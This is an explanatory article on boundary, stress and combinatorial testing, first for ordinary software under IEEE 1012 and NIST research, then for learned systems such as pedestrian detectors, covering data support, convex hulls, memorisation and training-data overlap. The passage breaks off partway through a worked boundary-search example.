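# Boundary, stress and extreme-input testing of learned systems, and whether it reaches rare inputs absent from training data

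## What do boundary, stress and combination tests involve for ordinary software?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Almost every program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so much of a tester's skill is in choosing which to use. A boundary test uses an input at the edge of a range. A stress test runs the program under conditions at or beyond the limits its designers planned for. A combination test uses particular values of several inputs together, because some faults appear only when two or more conditions coincide.

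Engineers developed boundary, stress and combination tests for software whose rules a person had written line by line. Standards bodies are now extending them to learned systems, such as a driverless car's pedestrian-recognition software, whose behaviour comes from example data. A learned system may well receive an input unlike any of its examples, and the people who rely on it want to know beforehand what it will do. Whether the tests can reveal this depends on how they work and on the assumptions behind them, both of which are easiest to see in ordinary software.

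### What the standard for critical software requires

Standard 1012 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers verification and validation. Verification means checking that each stage of development meets the conditions for that stage, and validation means checking that the product serves its intended use. In the first edition, IEEE (1986) required anyone following the standard to carry out a minimum set of tasks for critical software, meaning software whose failure could affect safety or cause large financial or social loss. It recommended the same tasks for all other software.

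One of those tasks is writing test plans. IEEE required the plan for testing the complete system to cover, at a minimum, performance "at boundaries" (for example, data and interfaces) and "under stress" conditions. The same requirement applied to integration tests, which developers run as they join the parts together. Tests of single components also had to cover error conditions.

In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) instead graded software by four integrity levels. At level 4, a failure has grave consequences that can't be mitigated, such as loss of life. At level 3, the consequences are serious, such as permanent injury, but can be at least partly mitigated. They are minor at level 2 and negligible at level 1. This scheme is an example, and a project may use another if it maps its own levels onto these. At levels 3 and 4, the verification and validation team must plan system, integration and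 component tests itself, and its plans must address boundaries and stress. At levels 1 and 2, the team mostly checks the developer's plans, using criteria that don't include boundaries or stress, and level 1 has no component test requirement.

IEEE (2025) published the current edition, 1012-2024, on 22 August 2025, nine months after approving it. Its keywords include artificial intelligence and machine learning, but keywords don't bind testers, and these alone are not evidence that the edition adds boundary or stress requirements for learned systems.

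IEEE's test-plan clauses of 1986 and 2004 specify what to test but not how to choose the values. They also don't require testing several extremes at once, so a plan that tests the highest speed on one day and the lowest temperature on another would meet the wording. In 2004, IEEE acknowledged that teams have only a finite set of techniques for an "unlimited combination of system conditions", and it left each project to define what counts as a reasonable body of evidence. Testers use techniques from other sources to choose values and combine extremes.

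### Choosing values at the edges

Testers usually start with equivalence partitioning. They divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try at least one member of each group. For example, an age field that accepts whole numbers from 18 to 65 has three partitions: 0 to 17 (too young), 18 to 65 (accepted), and 66 upwards (too old). Tests at, say, 10, 40 and 80 would cover all three.

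Those three tests would miss the most likely mistake, which is a limit in slightly the wrong place. Boundary value analysis therefore picks test inputs at and next to the edges of the partitions. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, by Hamburg and Roman, describes the procedure taught by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies testers. The tester identifies the possible values, divides them into partitions, and notes the smallest and largest value in each. For the age field, these are 0 and 17, 18 and 65, and 66, since the last partition has no maximum.

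In the two-value version, the tester tries each of these boundary values and its nearest neighbour in the adjoining partition. Since the neighbours are themselves boundary values, the set is 0, 17, 18, 65 and 66. The three-value version takes the neighbours on both sides of each boundary value, which adds 1, 16, 19, 64 and 67. A person's age cannot be −1, but a user can type −1 into a form, so a tester who wants to cover that input has to widen the domain first.

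Testing three values at each edge of a field can catch faults that testing two misses. Suppose a program should reject anyone for whom "age ≤ 17" holds, but the programmer writes "age = 17" by mistake. The tests at 17 and 18 both give the right answer, but the test at 16 exposes the fault because the program accepts a sixteen-year-old. Hamburg and Roman checked every such mistake at one edge of a similar field. Of ten wrong comparison operators, the two values nearest the edge caught eight, and three values caught all ten. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since tests at a field's other edges can catch the same mistakes. In the age example, the test at 0 also exposes "age = 17". But this happens by luck, and a tester cannot count on it when the program has further conditions in between.

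Boundary tests can also miss an error when the output is the same on both sides of the boundary. Hamburg and Roman give the example of a bank that charges 1% of a trade, rounded to the cent, with a minimum of €1. The rule changes at €100, but both rules give a fee of €1.00 just below and just above that amount, so tests at €100.00 and €100.01 pass even if the programmer put the switch in the wrong place. They solve this by treating the range from €99.50 to €100.49, where the two rules agree, as a separate partition and testing just outside it. A program that wrongly switches at €101 then fails the test at €100.50.

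The basic boundary technique applies to one ordered variable, and Hamburg and Roman point out that it does not readily extend to inputs with several dimensions. Testers often handle those by varying one input at a time. If an insurance form asks for an age between 18 and 65 and a sum between €1,000 and €100,000, the tester tries the edge values for age while holding the sum at some ordinary figure, and then does the reverse, so the tests never include a 65-year-old asking for €100,000.

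In worst-case boundary testing, the tester takes five values for each input (the minimum, one just above it, an ordinary value, one just below the maximum, and the maximum) and tries every combination across the inputs. This can reveal failures that occur only when certain values are combined. For example, two large numbers may each fit in the memory the programmer set aside, while their product does not. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two inputs need 5² = 25 tests, compared with 9 for one-at-a-time testing; four need 625, compared with 17; and ten need almost ten million, compared with 41. Adding one invalid value beyond each limit raises the five values to seven, and ten inputs then need about 282 million tests. Full worst-case testing therefore suits little beyond small modules with a few numerical inputs.

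### Stress and load

Load and stress tests vary the conditions under which a program processes its input, rather than the content of the input, which is what boundary value analysis varies. A load test applies the amount of work the designers expect, up to the stated maximum, such as a thousand simultaneous users on a booking site designed for a thousand. A stress test raises the load to that maximum and beyond, or takes resources away by filling the disk, restricting memory or cutting a network connection. The tester monitors response times, looks for lost or corrupted data, and checks whether the program recovers afterwards.

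Past the limit, the program need not do its normal job, but it should fail in an acceptable way, for instance by turning new users away while completing bookings already in progress. IEEE's 2004 edition similarly requires that software degrade gracefully after a hardware fault and that incorrect operator input not put the system into a dangerous state. A stress test therefore needs a separate statement of what counts as acceptable failure, because otherwise the tester learns only at what point the program broke.

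Heavy use exposes another kind of fault, which a high-volume test may not reproduce. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes software that runs for months without trouble and then fails when usage jumps, partly because new customers bring account records with combinations of values that had not occurred before. A stress test that sends the same ordinary transaction a million times would create the load without those records. The guide also describes a router that fails only for one protocol, and only when traffic exceeds a certain rate. To find that fault, a tester has to vary the load and the protocol together.

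### Covering combinations

In combinatorial testing, the tester lists the factors that may matter and a few values for each, then selects tests so that every combination of values of any *t* factors occurs at least once. When *t* = 2, this is called pairwise testing.

Consider a printer with four settings, each with three values: paper size, quality, ink and tray. Trying everything would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 tests. Four settings form six pairs, and each pair of settings has 3 × 3 = 9 pairings of values, so a full pairwise set has to contain 54 pairings. One print job contains six of them, one for each pair of settings. At least 54 ÷ 6 = 9 tests are therefore necessary, and nine turn out to be enough:

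| Test | Paper | Quality | Ink | Tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A5 | draft | black | upper |
| 2 | A5 | normal | grey | lower |
| 3 | A5 | fine | colour | manual |
| 4 | A4 | draft | grey | manual |
| 5 | A4 | normal | colour | upper |
| 6 | A4 | fine | black | lower |
| 7 | A3 | draft | colour | lower |
| 8 | A3 | normal | black | manual |
| 9 | A3 | fine | grey | upper |

Any two columns contain all nine pairings of their values. If the printer jams whenever someone prints in fine quality from the manual tray, test 3 will show it. But if it runs out of memory only on the largest paper, in fine quality and in colour, the tests will miss the failure, because no row combines those three values, even though together they make the heaviest job. The nine tests contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Pairwise testing gives no preference to extremes, so a tester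 who worries about a particular extreme combination has to add it by hand or raise *t*.

The method saves more tests as the number of factors grows. For ten on/off settings, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei cover every combination of three settings with 13 tests, against 1,024 for all combinations. For 34 such settings, they need 33 tests instead of about 17 billion. The number of tests is proportional to *v*<sup>*t*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of values for each, and *t* the number of factors in each combination. Adding factors therefore adds few tests, while raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*. To cover all three-way combinations of ten factors with four values each, a planned set needs 151 tests, while random selection would need more than 900.

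Most real inputs, such as a temperature or an account balance, can take too many values to combine directly, so the tester must first reduce each one to a few representative values. These can be boundary values, which brings at least some combined extremes into the test set. The quality of the tests then depends on the partitions used to choose those values.

### How many factors do real failures involve?

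The case for stopping at a small *t* rests on records of actual software failures. From 1999 onwards, Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST went through such records and counted how many conditions had to hold together for each failure to occur. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. This failure involves two factors, so testing all pairs of suitably chosen values would find it.

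The medical data came from 15 years of device recalls recorded by the US Food and Drug Administration. NIST researchers took the browser and server data from bug reports on early releases of Mozilla and Apache. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was building. By 2010 Kuhn, Kacker and Lei could compare six systems or groups of systems. The figures below show the cumulative percentage of failures triggered by a given number of factors or fewer.

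| System | Origin of the failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | products in use | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | development and beta releases | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | development and beta releases | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | development and integration tests | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
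| Network security software | products in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | errors planted by researchers | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

From such data Kuhn, Kacker and Lei derive an "interaction rule", which they present as an observed pattern: one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. The resulting advice is to test all combinations of four to six factors where much is at stake. They warn that pairwise testing alone may miss 10% to 40% of the bugs or more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite an earlier study that fits this warning, of planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the faults in the planner's ability to reach correct plans, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

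Failures may involve so few factors because of how people write programs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, the places where the code tests something and takes one path or another. In 74% of them the condition involved a single variable, and in 94% no more than two, though a few involved many more, including one with 19. If most branching conditions depend on one or two variables, then mistakes in those conditions should mostly need only one or two variables to expose them. Failures tended to involve somewhat more factors than the branches do, so this cannot be the full explanation, but it does connect the interaction rule to the way people structure code.

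The evidence has weaknesses. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 were described in enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions involved, and the poorly described failures could well be the complicated ones. More generally, a failure that needs eight unusual conditions at once will seldom happen, and when it does, the user may be unable to reproduce or describe it, so the records are most informative about failures that surface easily. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei raise a related possibility, that testing and use remove the simple faults first and leave those that involve more factors. Their own results are mixed on this. Medical devices in use failed in simpler ways than the browser did during development, but the network security products, also in use, had the smallest share of single-factor failures.

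Still, the ceiling has held up well. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they do not guarantee finding every defect. For ordinary software, that seems a fair description of a strong method, but the tests cover only combinations of the factors and values the tester has listed.

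### What the techniques assume

Boundary and stress tests require someone to have written down the limits. The age form is easy to test because its specification contains the numbers 18 and 65, and the booking site is easy to test because its designers stated a maximum number of users. Limits can also go out of date. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recount that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because a single factor, its horizontal velocity, exceeded the range that the earlier Ariane 4 had needed, which caused a numerical conversion in the software to fail.

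The program also has to treat inputs in the same partition alike. A tester who tries age 40 can conclude that 41 will work if the program follows the same path for both ages and the arithmetic on that path is correct for both. This is usually true of hand-written code, and the tester can often check by reading it. The exceptions occur where the program has a boundary that the specification lacks. On the US warship Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that brought down the ship's network. A tester who regarded zero as an ordinary value in the field's range would have had no reason to try it.

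Of these assumptions, the limit on interacting factors has the most data behind it, though the records have gaps and the assumption doesn't account for time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that covering combinations of values may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complicated series of events locked up critical processes.

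Finally, the tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for each test. IEEE's 2004 definition of a test case includes the expected results along with the inputs. For the age form, the tester can work out the correct output from the rule. For a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering all four-way combinations may take 20,000 tests, each of which needs a correct answer. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the most glaring problem and describe ways around it. The easiest is to look only for crashes, but this misses wrong answers from a program that keeps running. Programmers can instead build checks into the code, so that the program halts when, say, a balance and its transactions disagree; in tests of smart cards, such checks found 80% to 90% of the errors. The most thorough way is to write a mathematical model of the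 intended behaviour and compute the expected results from it, but this requires someone who can state that behaviour mathematically.

### The same techniques for AI systems

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international technical specification numbered TS 42119-2, applies the existing 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI systems, including learned ones. Testers must follow the series' test processes and documentation rules, and they can use its test design techniques, including equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis. The approach is risk-based, so the team chooses tests according to what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

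ISO/IEC also adds two levels of testing that ordinary software does not have. In data quality testing, the team examines the data used to produce the model. In model testing, it checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use, and ISO/IEC wants the initial model tests repeated periodically once the system is in service. Both normally come after unit testing, which checks individual pieces of code, and before the team puts the parts together. Unit testing typically covers the code beneath the model. The routine that loads an image has a stated maximum file size, so a tester can examine it as thoroughly as the age field, but the model that decides what the image shows has no such written limit to start from.

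## What changes when a system's behaviour is learned from data?

A developer who builds a pedestrian detector collects camera images, pays people to label the pedestrians in them, and trains a neural network on the labelled images instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. The network is a large formula that multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers. The weights start random. A training program runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developer freezes the weights, and the finished formula is the model.

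A model's accuracy on its training images is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard methods can fit over 90% of the training labels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even when the labels are random. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images as a test set. If these images and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution *P*, the share of errors on the test set estimates the probability of an error on the next input. For a model *h*, this is the probability that *h*(*x*) ≠ *y* when the input *x* and its correct label *y* are drawn from *P*. The same model can have a different error probability under a different *P*.

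Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. A taxi fleet that encounters half its pedestrians at night would miss 15.5% of them with the same detector. The detector's performance on any kind of pedestrian absent from the test set does not affect the score.

A finite dataset cannot include every event in an open environment, and the test score does not reveal the missing ones. Kroll and Berzins (2022) make this point in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, but their claim that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than test estimates is too strong, since a fleet that drove only by day would do better than 2.45%.

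### An early case that suited the old methods

Engineers tried boundary and stress tests on neural networks long before today's image models. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) set out NASA guidance that drew on a network flown in an experimental F-15. The network estimated 26 coefficients that describe an aircraft's stability and control, each from three to five inputs such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. The recommended tests included extreme inputs, conditions that cause extreme outputs, and heavy load. The guidance also recommended testing the entire boundary, or a sufficient sample of it, not just its corners and midpoints.

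This advice was realistic for that network because a tester can work through the range systematically when there are five inputs or fewer. The correct output was a known mathematical function, so a simulation could compute it at any point. In the published samples, the training data had sideslip angles of 0, 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, and the test data had angles between them, at 1, 3.5 and 6.25 degrees. The engineers also trained the network over a wider range of speeds and altitudes than it would operate in. Even so, Mackall and colleagues warned that a low average error doesn't show that training was adequate across the whole range.

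*Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) compiled more than five years of such work into a supplement to the 1998 edition of IEEE 1012. In a later article, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum judges that many of the early techniques remain relevant, but that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has added unsolved problems. One difference is the size of the networks relative to their training data. For a 1% error, the NASA guidance called for 100 training examples per weight, whereas the networks Feldman describes have many more adjustable parameters than examples.

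### Where the assumptions of software testing weaken

The specification for the age form in the previous section gave its limits, 18 and 65. A pedestrian detector's answer also changes at certain points, but these result from all its weights acting together, and nobody chose them or wrote them into the code. Kroll and Berzins describe the specification of such a system as implicit in the choice of data and training objective, so the tester has no written rule to test against. Engineers can add explicit limits around a model, such as the "clipping" described by Mackall and colleagues, in which the software replaces any output outside a permitted range with the nearest limit. A tester can check the clipping with ordinary boundary tests, but an output inside the permitted range may still be wrong.

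Testers of ordinary software also rely on neighbouring inputs following the same path, so a correct result at age 40 is evidence about age 41. This evidence is weaker for learned systems. In a technical report on testing AI, ISO/IEC (2020) define an adversarial example as a working input with small changes that lead the model to a wrong output with high confidence. Such inputs are usually found by deliberate search, and a model may well give stable outputs under most everyday changes. Still, a passed test on one image doesn't establish the result for another image that a person couldn't tell apart from it.

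The number of interacting inputs is also far larger. NIST's records of ordinary software failures involved at most six factors, but a single unit in a neural network can add up weighted values from every input, so the network's structure doesn't limit how many inputs can interact. Each small colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 3,072 numbers, and an ImageNet photograph typically contains 150,528. A tester could cover all pairs of pixel values with fairly little effort, but the resulting images would be coloured noise.

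Testers therefore combine features of the scene instead. For the pedestrian detector, suppose they list four factors with three values each:

| Factor | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog |
| Posture | standing, crouching, lying |
| Distance | near, medium, far |

This gives 81 combinations, and nine tests can cover every pair, as with the printer. But the printer's software read its four settings directly, while the detector receives only pixels. Two images of a person standing nearby on a clear day can differ in every pixel, and the model may detect the person in one and miss the person in the other. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, an article on automated driving, describes this as a gap between the symbolic level, at which people write requirements and operating conditions, and the statistical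 level, at which the model functions.

Finally, correct outputs are often hard to specify. ISO/IEC call this the main challenge in testing AI systems, and Pullum cites a survey in which engineers named it as one of the main difficulties. A person can label most street images, at a cost, but may be unsure how to label a reflection in a shop window or a child almost hidden behind a parked car. The F-15 engineers could use a simulation to determine the correct output, but no comparable formula exists for whether an image contains a pedestrian.

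### Three different boundaries

"Testing at the boundary" of a learned system can refer to three different boundaries. The first is the limit of the operating conditions that the developer has stated in a document. The second is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one output to another. The third is the edge of the data support, beyond which the developer's collection method could not have produced training examples. In the age form, the first two coincide if the programmer made no mistake, and the third doesn't exist.

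In fog, a detector's approved limit, the limit of its training data and the point where it fails can all be different. Suppose a developer approves the detector for visibility down to 50 metres, but the team that collected the training images never drove when visibility was below 100 metres. As the fog thickens, the model might stop detecting one particular pedestrian when visibility falls to 70 metres.

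| Boundary | What sets it | Position in the example | How a tester can find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of operating conditions | the developer's decision | 50 m | read the document |
| Decision boundary | the trained weights | 70 m for this pedestrian | run the model on many inputs |
| Edge of data support | the way the data were collected | 100 m | study the data and collection records |

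The detector is within its approved conditions at both 80 and 60 metres. At 80 it gives the right answer, although no training image supports that answer, and at 60 it misses the person. A boundary test at 50 metres would expose this failure but would not show where it begins. The decision boundary also depends on everything else in the image, so the detector might miss a pedestrian in a pale coat at 110 metres and still detect one with a bright umbrella at 40.

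The edge of the data support can lie within the ordinary range of inputs, not only at the extremes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes "holes" in training data, such as dog breeds missing from a set of dog pictures. If a team photographed pedestrians by day and at night but never at dusk, the data would have a hole in the middle of the ordinary range of light, and a tester who tried only the brightest and darkest scenes would miss it.

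Engineers can sometimes train a system on a range of inputs that encloses its operating range. They did this for the F-15 network, so every permitted combination of speed and altitude had training data around it. This was possible because speed and altitude are measured numbers and a simulation could generate data for any values, but nobody can define an equivalent range for street scenes.

### Three ways for an input to be missing

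An input may be absent from training because one known factor takes an extreme value. For the pedestrian detector, this could be an unlit country road darker than any night scene in the data. The tester knows that light matters and can measure it, so they can at least use boundary value analysis to choose darker scenes to test.

An unseen combination of values is harder to notice than a single unseen value. The training data may include people lying down, night scenes, fog and distant pedestrians, but no distant person lying down on a foggy night. Each value looks well represented when the developer counts it separately. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compositional shift" for cases where the inputs in service differ from the training data in several respects at once, such as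 when a doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. Combinatorial testing is designed to find such gaps, provided the tester has listed the factors involved.

A test plan can omit the factor that makes an input unusual. For example, a person in a mascot costume may step into the road outside a stadium in ordinary light and weather, with an ordinary posture and at an ordinary distance. A tester could run all 81 combinations of these four factors, with several images of each, and never include a costume. Adding clothing as a fifth factor with three values would raise the number of combinations to 243 and could cover the mascot, but it would not cover someone carrying a mattress on their back.

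Expert knowledge helps identify some unlisted factors. Mackall and colleagues note that a network for landing needs data on flap setting and landing-gear position as well as on speed, altitude and angle of attack, which an aeronautical engineer would know but a programmer might not. No expert has a complete list of the factors that matter on a public street. Wang and colleagues call a deployment "open-ended" when its designers cannot list or bound the changes that may occur, and note that no method limited to a set fixed in advance can cover such a deployment.

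These cases also differ geometrically. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes points between the known data, points beyond them in directions along which the data already vary, and points in a new dimension. Exceptional darkness is of the second kind, and an unseen combination can be too. If the data contain clear days, foggy days and clear nights, a foggy night is the fourth corner of a square, outside the triangle formed by the other three. The costume adds a dimension to the tester's description of the scene, because the value for costume was "none" in every training image.

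### Almost every new input lies outside the training set's hull

One possible test for novelty based on this geometry is to trust the model when a new input lies among the training examples and to be careful otherwise. "Among" is usually defined as inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a line, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest. On a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) reports that, as early as 1994, a researcher proposed the hull as a limit on where to trust a neural network.

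Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this rule fails because new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of *N* earlier points tends to 1 if *N* is above 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and to 0 if it is below. At *d* = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A point lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds the same sum for every training point. In thousands of dimensions there are so many possible weighted sums that nearly every new image exceeds all the training images on at least one of them.

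Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured three image datasets. In the raw pixels, the share of test images inside the hull became negligible well before they had used all the pixels. They then took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes internally for each image and selected 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The percentage of test images inside the hull fell quickly here as well:

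| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Since models classify many of these test images correctly, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that an input's position relative to the hull does not predict performance. An ordinary new photograph of a pedestrian at noon lies outside the hull, as do the mascot and an image of pure noise, so being outside it cannot define an unusual input. The result leaves open how a model will perform on truly unusual inputs.

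An input's distance from the training data is more informative than whether it lies inside the data's convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compared CIFAR-10 images with copies whose pixels had been randomly shuffled. Both the real and the shuffled test images lay outside the hull of the training images, but the real ones were much closer to it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the 128 internal values of small image classifiers to eight or even four numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. Closeness to training examples still predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did, especially in the better models.

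These findings are compatible, because whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates used. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that both sides are probably right. The evidence on closeness matters more to a tester. It suggests that errors become more likely as inputs move away from the training data, but that there is no sharp edge for a boundary test to target.

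How quickly they become more likely depends on the task. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that networks can extrapolate further than pessimistic guarantees imply when the function they approximate is smooth enough. An aircraft coefficient that varies gently with speed might be smooth enough, but a detector's output has to jump from "no person" to "person". In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. This fits the paper's conclusion that classification gets worse when test data lie outside the training domain.

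### Rare groups and memorisation

Inputs can be missing from training data purely by chance, as well as because the data collection left them out. Feldman treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles. A few are common, and the rest form a long tail of individually rare ones. He reproduces a chart from earlier work that shows such a distribution for which parts of people are visible in photographs. In any sample of *n* examples from a long tail, some subpopulations will appear once and some won't appear at all.

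Suppose only one training image shows a person in a mascot costume. The learning algorithm can fit its label or ignore it as an outlier. If mascots make up about one in *n* images, where *n* is the number of training images, fitting the label will probably help with future mascots. If they are far rarer, it will hardly matter. One example is not enough to determine which is the case, so the best policy is to fit all such examples, including those too rare to matter. Feldman calls a label memorised when the model gets it right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong without it. He measures memorisation as the difference between the probabilities of a correct answer with and without the example in the training set.

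He proves that an algorithm loses accuracy if it does not fit such single examples, and calculates the loss for a standard case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that does not fit them well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

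With the same frequencies, roughly 37,000 of the 50,000 subpopulations would not appear in the training data. Each is rare, but together they would account for about 17% of future inputs. A held-out test set from the same distribution would contain many of these inputs, so its average score would reflect them. It would not give a reliable score for any single missing subpopulation, because most would appear in the test set once or not at all.

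Feldman's proof uses a simplified setting in which the algorithm often cannot infer the label of one subpopulation from the others. Later experiments support the basic idea. He and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from image datasets lowered accuracy significantly, and they identified pairs of unusual images in which classifying the test image correctly depended on one similar training image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support from language tasks, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that a model can combine memorised rare features in ways it has not seen. A detector that had memorised a few mascots in daylight might therefore recognise one at night.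 A detector with no mascots in its training data would have to rely on a mascot's resemblance to something else.

### Was the input really absent?

A developer can check a dataset of a few thousand street images for mascots by going through the files. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the public web. Finding one mascot would prove that a dataset contains them, but ruling them out would require searching all of the data and defining what counts as a mascot.

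A model's success on unusual test images can mislead if its training data contained similar images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did well on sketches and paintings, while older models trained on photographs did badly. Many researchers took this as a sign that CLIP could handle kinds of images it had not been trained on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that accuracy rose with a test image's similarity to the training data, but that a new model trained without near-copies of the test images still generalised well.

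*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing near-copies was not enough, because it took out particular sketches but left others in the same style. Among about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection used for such training, at least 16 million were sketches, paintings or similar renditions, and even the dataset without near-copies was at least 6.4% renditions. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions, which suggests that much of its apparent skill with unfamiliar styles had come from seeing those styles in training.

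That study required a public dataset and a lot of work. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand to build automatic classifiers, which still marked a quarter of the collection as ambiguous at their default settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tuned the classifiers to make few false identifications, and at that setting the natural-image classifier recognised fewer than half of the natural images in the test sets. A search for mascots would need the opposite tuning, to avoid missing any. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone would then have to check 200,000 images.

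Outsiders cannot search the training data of many commercial models. Wang and colleagues note that developers often disclose little or nothing about this data, and that a model usually goes through several stages of training, so an input can be covered by the data from one stage but not another. Researchers then have to estimate how much their test inputs overlap with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a set of unusual test images for models that handle both pictures and text, compares its images with the training data of open-source models. It concludes with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of such models, the overlap is no more than 5%. It then uses this result as a premise when judging closed models, whose training data may be quite different.

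When a model does well on supposedly novel inputs, it may generalise well, or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, the benchmark may resemble data used in training. In the second case, the result doesn't show how the model handles inputs that were absent from training.

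## Can testers find the boundaries a learned system has drawn?

Nobody specifies how thick fog must be before a pedestrian detector stops detecting people, but a tester can find out by running the detector. Boundary search automates this with a program that looks for pairs of inputs that are close together but receive different outputs. The tester then examines the pairs. This is the nearest equivalent of boundary value analysis for learned systems.

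### Measuring and closing the gap

Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, borrowed the idea of a derivative from mathematics. For a program *P* and two inputs *a* and *b*, they divide the change in output by the change in input:

*d*<sub>out</sub>(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) ÷ *d*<sub>in</sub>(*a*, *b*)

For a classifier, the change in output is usually 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. In the age form, which accepts ages from 18 to 65, the pair 17 and 18 scores 1, the pair 10 and 40 scores 1/30, and the pair 30 and 31 scores 0. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) defines a boundary as a place where scores are high. Boundary testing then means checking whether the program's boundaries are where people expect them.

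The simplest way to find a high-scoring pair is to start with two inputs that receive different outputs and keep halving the distance between them. In the earlier fog example, the detector began to miss one pedestrian when visibility fell to 70 metres. Suppose the tester knows only that it detects this person at 100 metres and misses them at 50.

| Visibility tried (m) | Result | Remaining pair (m) | Score |
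| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 100 | missed, detected | 50 and 100 | 0.02 |
| 75 | detected | 50 and 75 | 0.04 |
| 62.5 | missed | 62.5 and 75 | 0.08 |
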